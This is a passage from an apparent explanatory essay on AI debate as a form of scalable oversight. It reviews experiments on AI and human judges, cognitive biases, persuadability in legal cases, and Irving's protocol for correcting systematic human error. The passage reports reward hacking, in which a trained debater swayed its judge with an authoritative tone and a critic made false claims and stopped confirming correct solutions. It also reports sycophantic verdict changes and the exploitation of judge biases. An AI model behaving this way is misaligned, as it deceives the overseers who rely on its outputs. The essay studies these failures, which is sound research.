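| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

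The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. They come mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

The researchers identify two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better at this than the judge, so its criticism couldn't help. A larger gap in general ability isn't enough. Qwen3-4B trails its debater by 13 points at solving the problems and gained nothing, while Qwen3.5-35B trails its debater by about 9 points and gained a lot. It also isn't enough for the debater to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since this was true in all five pairs, including the two that gained nothing.

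Second, the judge must check what the critic says. Suppose the critic claims that a program gives the wrong output when the input is an empty list. The judge can trace what the program does with an empty list and see whether the critic is right, or it can decide whether the expert who approves or the one who objects sounds more convincing. The gpt-oss judge took the second approach much more often when a critic was present. It checked for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate.

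Both conditions held in all three successful pairs and failed in both unsuccessful ones, so the experiment can't show whether one of them matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. But the conditions make sense, because a judge can't learn from a critic who knows no more than she does, and she can't tell a good critic from a bad one without checking the critic's claims.

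Rebuttals made no measurable difference to how well judges did. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who read the whole debate 94–99% of the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also found that three rounds were no better than one. This fits poorly with the theory, in which a longer exchange lets the judge settle harder questions. However, a single failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, so these tasks may leave little to argue about after the first objection. Rebuttals could still be useful in training, which this experiment didn't test.

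The critic has to be better than the judge, but debate may also fail if the debaters are too far ahead of the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, which are used to compare the strength of chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent. They modeled a chain in which a trusted AI model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other oversight games, which involve finding hidden enemies, spotting sabotaged code and giving strategic advice. All of these rates fall when the system being overseen is stronger. The games have different rules, so this doesn't prove that debate is the best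 method, and 51.7% would be a poor success rate for any safety measure.

### Judges who already have an opinion

QuALITY's stories are fiction, so judges usually start with no idea which answer is right, whereas people who judge real disputes often have opinions before they hear the arguments.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge, for example, whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Half of these judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held skeptical ones. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven points. Consultancy barely changed overall accuracy (61.4% before, 60.0% after), but it lowered the mainstream group's accuracy. When a consultant argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the true one, only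 49% still had the right answer at the end.

The public disagreed about these claims, but experts had checked each one against scientific articles, so they are controversial in a different way from a contested reading. The debaters could also cite sources that the judges hadn't read. An AI system that cites the right article can correct a judge who doesn't know about it, which makes this setting closer to the hidden-story experiments than to *Yates*.

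*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an experiment with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew much about. To separate what people believed beforehand from what the debate taught them, the researchers wrote one true and one false general belief for each topic, and arranged each condition so that about half of the participants started with the true belief and half with the false one. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them, and chose again.

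For example, somebody who believes that supersonic passenger planes never existed will probably accept the false statement that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, and reject the true statement that it restricted an existing market. Balancing the groups this way keeps debate from looking successful just because most of the judges already knew the answer. It also lets the researchers see whether debate leads people to abandon correct beliefs.

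Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, even though consultancy made people more confident. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% isn't far above the 50% that guessing would give. Confidence was a better guide to whether judges were right after a debate, though. A little over a quarter of the judges were at least 85% confident, and 75% of those were right.

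The researchers also tested whether what people learned from a debate helped them answer a related question. After the debate about 1970s policy, for instance, they asked about a supersonic plane crash in 2000. People answered the related questions correctly 58.4% of the time, nearly the same as on the questions they had heard debated, but with this sample the result could still be due to chance.

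### AI judges and panels

AI judges did less well in the same experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and several weaker models judged. Without debate, most of the commercial models were already right about 85–93% of the time, presumably because they had learned the facts in training. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop wasn't quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

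To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed AI judges to hold the true or the false general belief. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debates to 8.1% after them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the judges were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave AI judges human-like backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

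Appeals courts use several judges, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests whether having several judges helps. When the researchers combined people's separate verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving confident votes more weight brought accuracy to 65.3%, the best result for people in any condition. Discussion didn't help, since in groups that talked after the debate, 63.0% had the right answer before the conversation and 62.2% had it afterward.

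Voting didn't significantly improve AI judges, and panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% when all the judges were copies of one model and had to agree. In seven-judge panels of copies that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority who were right switched to a wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. When the panel combined different models with different backgrounds, right judges in the minority switched 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers varied the models and backgrounds together, so they can't say which helped.

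### What the judge of a legal dispute can see

In *Yates*, everyone can read the words "any record, document, or tangible object". A debate about what they mean is therefore like a debate about a visible program or puzzle, where the gains are smaller and depend on the critic knowing more than the judge. A good critic could still point out something the judge missed, such as that "makes a false entry in" fits a ledger better than a fish, and the judge could confirm this by rereading the sentence.

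But the judge can't check how much that observation should count. A reading that fits one verb badly may still be the better reading, whereas a program that fails on an empty list is wrong without further argument. The first condition is also harder to apply, because no test shows whether a critic is better than a judge at deciding if a fish is a tangible object. With code, we know that some critics are better than their judges because tests show which programs work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that debate might break a vague judgment into smaller objections that a judge can assess more reliably, but presents this as a hypothesis.

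The sources around the statute, however, may be too long for a judge to read in full. If 300 decisions of about 5,000 words each bear on Justice Kagan's point about how courts had read similar phrases, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 100 hours. A judge without that much time depends on what the debaters quote, much like a judge who can't see the story.

Debate might be quite useful here, because software can verify the quotations, as it did for Khan and colleagues, and an opponent can supply the sentence that a misleading quotation leaves out. The opponent's silence can also be informative. Kagan wrote that she knew of no other case in which the Court had begun with a statute's title. No quotation could prove that there wasn't one, just as no inked pixel could prove that a digit wasn't an 8. But a strong opponent would have every reason to look for a counterexample, so failing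 to produce one is some evidence that none exists. It isn't conclusive, because debaters miss things. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong.

A legal record also differs from a hidden story because a judge can open any decision in it, so the experiments by Parrish and colleagues are relevant too. Their judges could look at the story but had no time to read all of it, and they benefited from excerpts but not from arguments. If the whole dispute depended on the 1947 decision about headings, a judge might need only the citation, since she could read the case herself. With 300 decisions, even choosing which to read would take a long time, and she would need more help from the debaters.

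At best, this kind of help gives the judge as much knowledge as someone who has read everything. That is enough in the QuALITY experiments, because the researchers kept only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer. Even so, the debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* rated a tenth of the questions as completely ambiguous. On those questions, the judge had to guess which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. A court that asks what Congress had in mind has a similar task, but Congress never marked an answer. The Justices in *Yates* split after seeing the same materials, so the case would not have qualified for QuALITY.

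## Can debaters win by exploiting the judge's errors?

A judge who has seen every relevant passage can still weigh them badly. Random mistakes roughly cancel out over many debates, but a debater can predict and exploit a systematic error. For example, if a judge tends to trust whoever sounds more like a lawyer, a debater can learn to sound like one whichever reading it defends.

### Belief bias

Irving and colleagues list a version of this problem first among their reasons to worry about debate. Suppose Alice opens with a false claim that the judge already believes. Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, so it may fail to persuade the judge even if it is sound. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic.

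The theorem about debate suggests that judges don't have to be perfect. Above some level of competence, only the debaters' abilities limit what a debate can settle. In case people fall below that level, Irving and colleagues proposed five remedies:

1. Take a majority vote of several judges.
2. Find out who judges better, and give those people more weight.
3. Change the instructions or the conditions. People can score higher on science tests, for instance, when the instructions focus on knowledge and not on belief.
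4. Find out which questions people can't judge with confidence.
5. Teach people to judge better, or let them practice.

Some of these proposals are hard to apply to a contested reading. Irving and colleagues suggested identifying the better judges by comparing them with a majority vote or by giving them an independent test. In *Yates*, a comparison with the majority would rate the four dissenters as worse judges just because they were outvoted. A reasoning test might show which Justices accept invalid arguments for conclusions they like, but not which Justices give a statutory heading the right weight. A court may also have to decide a question even when it knows it can't judge it with confidence.

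Strong debaters would also try to influence the judge's bias. Irving and colleagues expect this to help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and to hurt otherwise. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, both mainstream and skeptical judges became more accurate, which suggests that debate can reduce bias when scientific articles settle the matter. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda still lists systematic human error as an open problem, with causes including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

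### Detective stories with a known culprit

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much a debater's style can influence a verdict. In debates about four detective stories, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both could interpret the facts but not invent any.

The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using either anchoring (the pull of early information), greater length, fallacious reasoning, or professional-sounding jargon. They rewrote the arguments of the culprit's accuser in some debates and those of the other debater in the rest. Each of 369 people judged one of 68 debates and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit.

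The first speaker won over 67% of judges when using one of the styles, but only 50% when the second speaker used one. Liu and colleagues estimate that using a style raised a speaker's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is roughly half of that difference. Estimates for the four separate styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the experiment shows that the styles worked as a group but not which of them worked.

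Six AI models first judged each debate, and the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model moved toward the side with the style and none moved away. Ordinary jargon might therefore have less effect than 8.6 points. But a trained debater's rhetoric would also be selected, because training favors arguments that sway a judge. The longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason, so a judge who preferred them wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

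Only 30% of the judges correctly identified which side had used a rhetorical style. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. People may discount rhetoric once they notice it, but those who already disagreed with a debater may also have been quicker to notice its rhetoric.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But that debater always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap could partly reflect which stories were harder.

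Evenly matched debaters would both use whatever rhetoric works, and the effects might cancel out. Liu and colleagues tested only debates in which one side used such rhetoric, and they told that side what to do. Their result shows that people are susceptible to it, but not how often a trained debater would exploit that susceptibility.

The stories resemble *Yates* in that both sides argue from the same facts, which allow competing interpretations. But each story has a culprit, and some kinds of evidence point to that person. Judges who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A judge in *Yates* has no comparable evidence, because nobody disputes what happened to the fish.

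### Checking that makes a judge more confident

A judge can also mislead herself while checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, ran two experiments on simple methods for helping people evaluate an AI system's answers. Neither method had an overall advantage. In the main experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

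Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed earlier work that seemed to show that such a method helped. They suspect that people answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the AI system. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the system is right about 70% of the others. Together they will be right 82% of the time, which looks like successful oversight even though she caught no mistakes on questions she couldn't already answer. If the questions become so hard that she knows none of the answers, she will accept everything the system tells her.

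Neither experiment tested debate, and Recchia and colleagues warn that we can learn little from their results about more elaborate methods. An opposing debater could help by pointing out evidence that the judge wouldn't have looked for. But a judge who starts out favoring one reading of a statute and has 300 old decisions to search can probably find several that support it without a debater's help.

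Legal training doesn't remove these tendencies. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites experiments that found confirmation bias and anchoring in jurors and professional judges. It also cites studies that found asylum and immigration decisions varied enormously from judge to judge, even though the courts assigned the cases at random.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

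Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use. Debaters could also learn such styles in training without being told to, because training reinforces whatever wins.

Exploiting a judge's errors is already a problem in ordinary training. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, an AI model learns to get higher scores for its work from another model. It may learn to exploit the scorer's errors, so that its scores rise while its work stays the same or gets worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

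Early attempts to train debaters didn't make judges significantly more accurate. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first such gain, on questions about stories. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether an opponent can stop a model from exploiting its judge.

The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model played Alice, and the judge saw only her solution. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticized the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers did not train the judge, and in both versions they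 used the true answers only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy eventually fell. She had learned to sway the judge with an authoritative tone and other devices unrelated to mathematics. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

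| Training method | Alice's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward depends on the true answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between ordinary AI feedback and training on the true answers, a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse after its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

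This success required a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without one, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them somehow. Limits of 50 to 150 words worked, but they kept Bob from explaining subtle errors. In a legal debate, 150 words would be enough to point out that "makes a false entry in" doesn't fit a fish, but not to discuss how courts had read similar phrases in 300 decisions.

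Rewards influenced the debaters' behavior more than instructions did. The researchers told Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely did later. In another experiment, they told Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. Alice's behavior fits the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least in mathematics. Bob's behavior is less encouraging, since a critic who objects to everything doesn't help the judge recognize a correct solution.

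Bob also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as a problem that didn't make clear whether complex numbers were allowed. These complaints rarely won him a majority of the judge's votes. In *Yates*, the whole dispute was over an ambiguous phrase, so a judge couldn't dismiss such an objection as a quibble.

The judge was easier to fool when the researchers weakened it by keeping it from reasoning at length, and Bob often persuaded it with false claims about what Alice had written. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge. So rebuttals can help in training even though they made no measurable difference in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with the stronger judge.

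Alice also learned to exploit the judge faster when she had fewer problems to train on. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes much the same errors from one problem to the next, while each problem requires its own mathematics. The same could be true in law. A judge who is too impressed by jargon will probably be impressed by it in every case, so a debater who learned to use jargon in contract disputes could also use it in an argument about Section 1519.

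Wells and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result from a similar setup. Their solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and tightly limited the model's reasoning.

The solver's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because a solver facing an unfair critic still does better with a correct solution than with a wrong one. A developer who only wants good solutions might accept a worse judge, but a court that relies on the verdict can't, because every correct argument the judge rejects is a case wrongly decided.

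All of these results come from mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

### Letting one side overwrite the judge

Better training can't fix the problem if the judge's errors would lead even perfect debaters to a wrong answer. Irving points out that if people are systematically biased, even examining every branch of an argument may give an unsafe answer, and a debate that reproduces that answer will also be unsafe. Buhl and colleagues leave open how low systematic error must be for their safety case.

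In May 2025, Irving proposed a partial solution in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, written ε, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false, with two extra rules:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of all the questions people might have to answer.
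2. Whenever the debate needs a human answer to a question in this set, Bob can replace that answer with any other.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's claim is false and depends on human errors, Bob can correct all of those errors, since there are at most ten.

But Bob can also overwrite correct answers. If Alice's claim is true but every argument for it needs one particular answer, he will change that answer and win. If she has eleven sufficient arguments that rely on different answers, he can't block them all. When both sides play perfectly, Alice wins only if she would still have a sufficient argument whichever answers Bob changed within his limit. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims in order to reject false ones that depend on the judge's mistakes.

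Bob's set may be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, named Cliff, before the debate, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The developer would also try Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't claim too many. Cliff has to work out in advance which answers will matter, and Irving admits this could be very hard. Irving also isn't sure what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power.

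Another problem is which questions ε is a fraction of. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could bring them only questions from that 1%. The developer could instead measure errors on the questions that debates actually produce, which are known because the trained debaters generate them. Irving notes that it is still an assumption that people are nearly always right about these questions.

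Wei Dai raised two objections in the comments. One was that it is hard to see how anyone could measure ε without true answers.

His other objection is that a debate may depend on only a few answers. He imagined replacing the human with a black box that always correctly reports whether a computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove the answer without the box. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob gets to choose which answers to overwrite after seeing the question.

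Irving replied only to the objection about measuring ε. He suggested comparing people's usual answers with those of more expert teams, but he considers it hard to know which questions to sample. His fallback is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. He conceded that this "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what still allows useful progress rather than by what is safe.

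Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the theory of human error needs to be much more complex. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and many of those mistakes are random. When somebody manipulates them, their mistakes can all go in the same direction, and a single number doesn't capture that difference.

### Overwriting an answer in *Yates*

The earlier example used invented weights for *Yates* that gave the broad reading 10 points and the narrow reading 9. Each weight is now a human answer, and Bob can overwrite one of them.

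If Alice defends the broad reading, Bob lowers the weight of the ordinary meaning of "tangible object" from 6 to 0, and she loses 9 to 4. If she defends the narrow reading, she is already behind, so Bob wins without changing any weights.

Bob might still win even if the judge found the case easy. Suppose she agrees with Justice Kagan that the phrase is plain, and gives its ordinary meaning a weight of 12. The broad reading now leads 16 to 9, but Bob can overwrite the 12 with a 0 and win 9 to 4 again. Under this protocol, an argument that rests mainly on one point is fragile however strong that point is. Kagan could reasonably object that a judge is less likely to be wrong about the plain meaning of a phrase than about anything else.

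Alice is in a stronger position with the laptop full of catch records. She can argue that it stores information, which is enough on either reading, or that the broad reading is right and a laptop is an object. Bob has to change at least two of the judge's answers to defeat both arguments, so he loses if he can change only one.

Whether Bob can win by exploiting the judge's errors depends on how many answers he can overwrite, and so on which questions we count. If we count only the six weights in *Yates*, one answer is about 17% of the total. With any smaller ε, Bob can't overwrite any answers, and the protocol offers no protection from the judge's errors. If we count 1,000 questions from across the criminal code, an ε of 1% lets him overwrite ten answers, which is enough to defeat the laptop argument too. Dai's objection applies here because only a few of the questions in a legal code bear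 on any one case.

A developer could still set ε by Irving's practical method, raising it until settled cases such as the laptop started to come out wrong and then lowering it a little. But this would show only how large ε can be before settled cases come out wrong, not how often judges are wrong about close ones.

The protocol also assumes that each small question has a right answer. If two competent judges weigh the heading differently and neither is mistaken, Bob isn't correcting an error when he overwrites one judge's answer with the other's. A reading that survived these changes would still win when a judge takes a different view on a few points. That would be worth knowing, but few contested readings are likely to survive.

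### Juries with different blind spots

In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument toward a judge's blind spots. He proposes *debate-by-jury*, in which several people judge the debate, as a partial remedy.

The reasoning goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry. Suppose nine jurors vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 73% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, so the jury does worse than a single juror. A debater who wants to mislead a jury will therefore look for a question that most jurors get wrong.

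The gain also disappears if the jurors make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of AI models. On one test, jurors that were copies of a Qwen3 model had error correlations of about 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. At a correlation of 0.95, the average of nine votes is barely less noisy than a single vote. Juries that mixed different families of models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. Mixing can still help, as it did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* when mixed panels discussed a case. But no jury can correct for a consideration that all the jurors miss and neither debater raises.

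A diverse jury should help most against rhetoric that works on only some people. If one juror is too impressed by dictionaries and another by Senate reports, a debater can't win over both with the same trick. Diversity helps less if nearly everyone favors longer arguments or the first speaker.

Jurors can also disagree without making any errors. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision of AI in *AI alignment is a human problem*, but a jury's vote combines the two. Imagine a jury for *Yates* with some jurors who care only about text and others who care only about purpose, with the same scores as the text judge and the purpose judge in the two-statement debate. A jury of five text jurors and four purpose jurors would decide that the statute covers the fish, and swapping one text juror for a purpose juror would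 reverse the decision. We could use Condorcet's reasoning to decide which jury to trust only if we already knew which group was more likely to be right.

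## What happens when AI advocates argue questions with no agreed answer?

Experimenters can't measure a judge's accuracy on a question with no agreed answer, but they can test whether the verdict changes when they change who argues or who speaks first. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, did this with real cases that had divided appeals judges. Their experiment is the most direct evidence on how AI judges handle contested legal questions, although the two sides could not respond to each other's arguments.

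### Fifteen split decisions

Suttle and Lillis used 15 cases: five from the US federal appeals courts, five from the Court of Appeal for England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. At least one judge had dissented in each, which they took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about it. (Judges also split over how a settled standard applies to particular facts, so not every split decision is a dispute about what a text means.)

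GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. Suttle and Lillis chose these models because early tests suggested that some were more persuasive than others. Each advocate read a summary of the facts and the central legal issue, then wrote five arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case. It wrote another five per side after reading a summary of the arguments from the real case. Each advocate produced 300 arguments, for a total of 1,200.

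The judges were 20 AI models or model versions, such as the same model with more or less time to reason. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal issue and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The judge then chose which party should win. The experiment produced about 24,000 verdicts.

The experiment is an assigned debate with one statement per side and no rebuttals. Nobody trained the advocates to win, and some judges were at least as capable as the advocates. GPT-5.1, for example, judged arguments by GPT-4o. So the experiment tests how AI judges respond to opposed legal arguments, which is only one part of AI debate.

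### How to measure persuadability

Persuadability is how far a judge's decision depends on who argues and not on the case itself. Each advocate appeared at random on either side of each case, so a judge who ignored the quality of the arguments would let each advocate win about half of the time. For a pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis measure how far the results depart from half:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

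Here m₁ and m₂ are the number of times each advocate won, and n is the number of trials. Suppose GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o argue 100 trials before the same judge, and GPT-5.1 wins 75. The judge's persuadability is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one advocate always won. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the more successful advocate's win rate.

The overall score is the sum of the differences for all six pairs of advocates, divided by twice the total number of trials. A judge who flipped a coin would still score slightly above zero on average, because the formula counts a lead by either advocate. With 100 trials per pair, that average would be about 0.04.

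Every judge was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. The biggest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o.

To see how large this effect is, suppose that in every case either the better advocate wins whichever side it argues, or the same side wins whoever argues it. A 63% win rate for the better advocate then means that the choice of advocate decided 26% of the cases, and a 90% win rate means that it decided 80%.

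### Judges who only look steady

A low score could mean that a judge decides independently, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one, in which case neither advocate can gain an advantage. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to separate these possibilities.

In one, they repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. In the other, the judge first decided each case without hearing arguments, then reconsidered it with a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. This is close to consultancy, because nobody opposes the argument.

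| Judge | Strongest advocate's win rate over the weakest | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

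(The first three rows show the versions with more reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns. The win rates are for advocates who hadn't seen the real case's arguments.)

Reversing the order changed 58% of GPT-5-nano's verdicts, about as many as we would expect from flipping a coin, and it usually agreed with the advocate when it heard only one side, although it looks like the most independent judge in the second column. Mistral Small has the same win rate as GPT-5.1, but its other results are much worse. DeepSeek-chat nearly always sided with the better advocate and was fairly consistent when the order changed, so it could tell the arguments apart but seems to have had few firm views of its own.

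The larger Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly kept their original answer when given an argument against it. This suggests that their moderate scores reflect some judgment of their own.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11% of the time when it saw only the facts and the opposing argument, but 55% of the time when the opposing argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Two opposed advocates largely remove the problem, because there is no single user to agree with. This gives debate an advantage over consultancy even when nobody knows the right answer.

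### The same question twice

Reversing the order in which the 20 judges heard the parties changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Three judges significantly favored the party they heard first, and five favored the second. The other 12 had no clear preference, but reversing the order still changed some of their verdicts.

Some of those verdicts might have changed anyway, because AI models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Without any arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so inconsistency alone probably doesn't explain why 18% of its verdicts changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time and changed 11% of its verdicts, so the order of the arguments may have made little difference. A cleaner test would give a judge the same two arguments twice in the same order, because reading two good arguments could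 itself make a judge less consistent.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, studied this inconsistency on a larger scale. They collected 500 US federal appeals cases in which the judges had split two to one. An AI model summarized the facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognize the case. The researchers then asked three models who should win, 20 times for each case, using identical wording and setting the models' randomness as low as possible.

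Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0%, and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These models are now old, but the newer judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiment weren't fully consistent either.

A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers that the same model gave to the same question and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments. One case depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. Answers that concluded the limit met this standard upheld it, and the others struck it down.

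We would expect this if the arguments are closely balanced. In the invented weights for *Yates*, raising the weight of the heading and neighboring sections from 3 to 4 reversed the result. A model that chose 3 on one run and 4 on the next would give opposite answers and defend each competently.

Inconsistency is an unreliable sign of a hard case, however. All three models were inconsistent on only 24 of the 500 cases, compared with about 12 expected if their inconsistencies were unrelated. When one model answered a case both ways, another often gave the same answer all 20 times.

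Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to a Virginia judge who decided a custody dispute by tossing a coin and was removed from office by the state's supreme court. A developer could avoid this comparison by asking a model 20 times and taking the majority answer. That would make the answer more predictable but hide whether the vote was 20–0 or 11–9, which a court would probably want to know.

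Small changes in a question's wording can also reverse an AI model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes a study that took the questions Judge Newsom had asked AI models about the ordinary meaning of words and looked for slight rewordings that would produce the opposite answer. The researchers found some, but because they were searching for them, the study doesn't show how often answers would flip in normal use.

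### What is a lie when nobody knows the truth?

In most debate experiments, the liar is whoever has to defend the wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that lying normally means defending a claim you believe is false, so someone who sincerely defends a false claim is only mistaken. This definition still makes sense when there is no ground truth, as long as we can find out what a debater believes.

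Carro and colleagues tried to identify the beliefs of four AI models by asking each model 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each. They treated a model's most common answer to a question as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged debates between the four models. In each debate, one side argued for an answer and the other against it, with three turns each. A debater counts as lying when it argues against the answer it gave earlier. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak way to measure belief, but it begins to address Irving's problem that nobody can check an accusation of bad faith.

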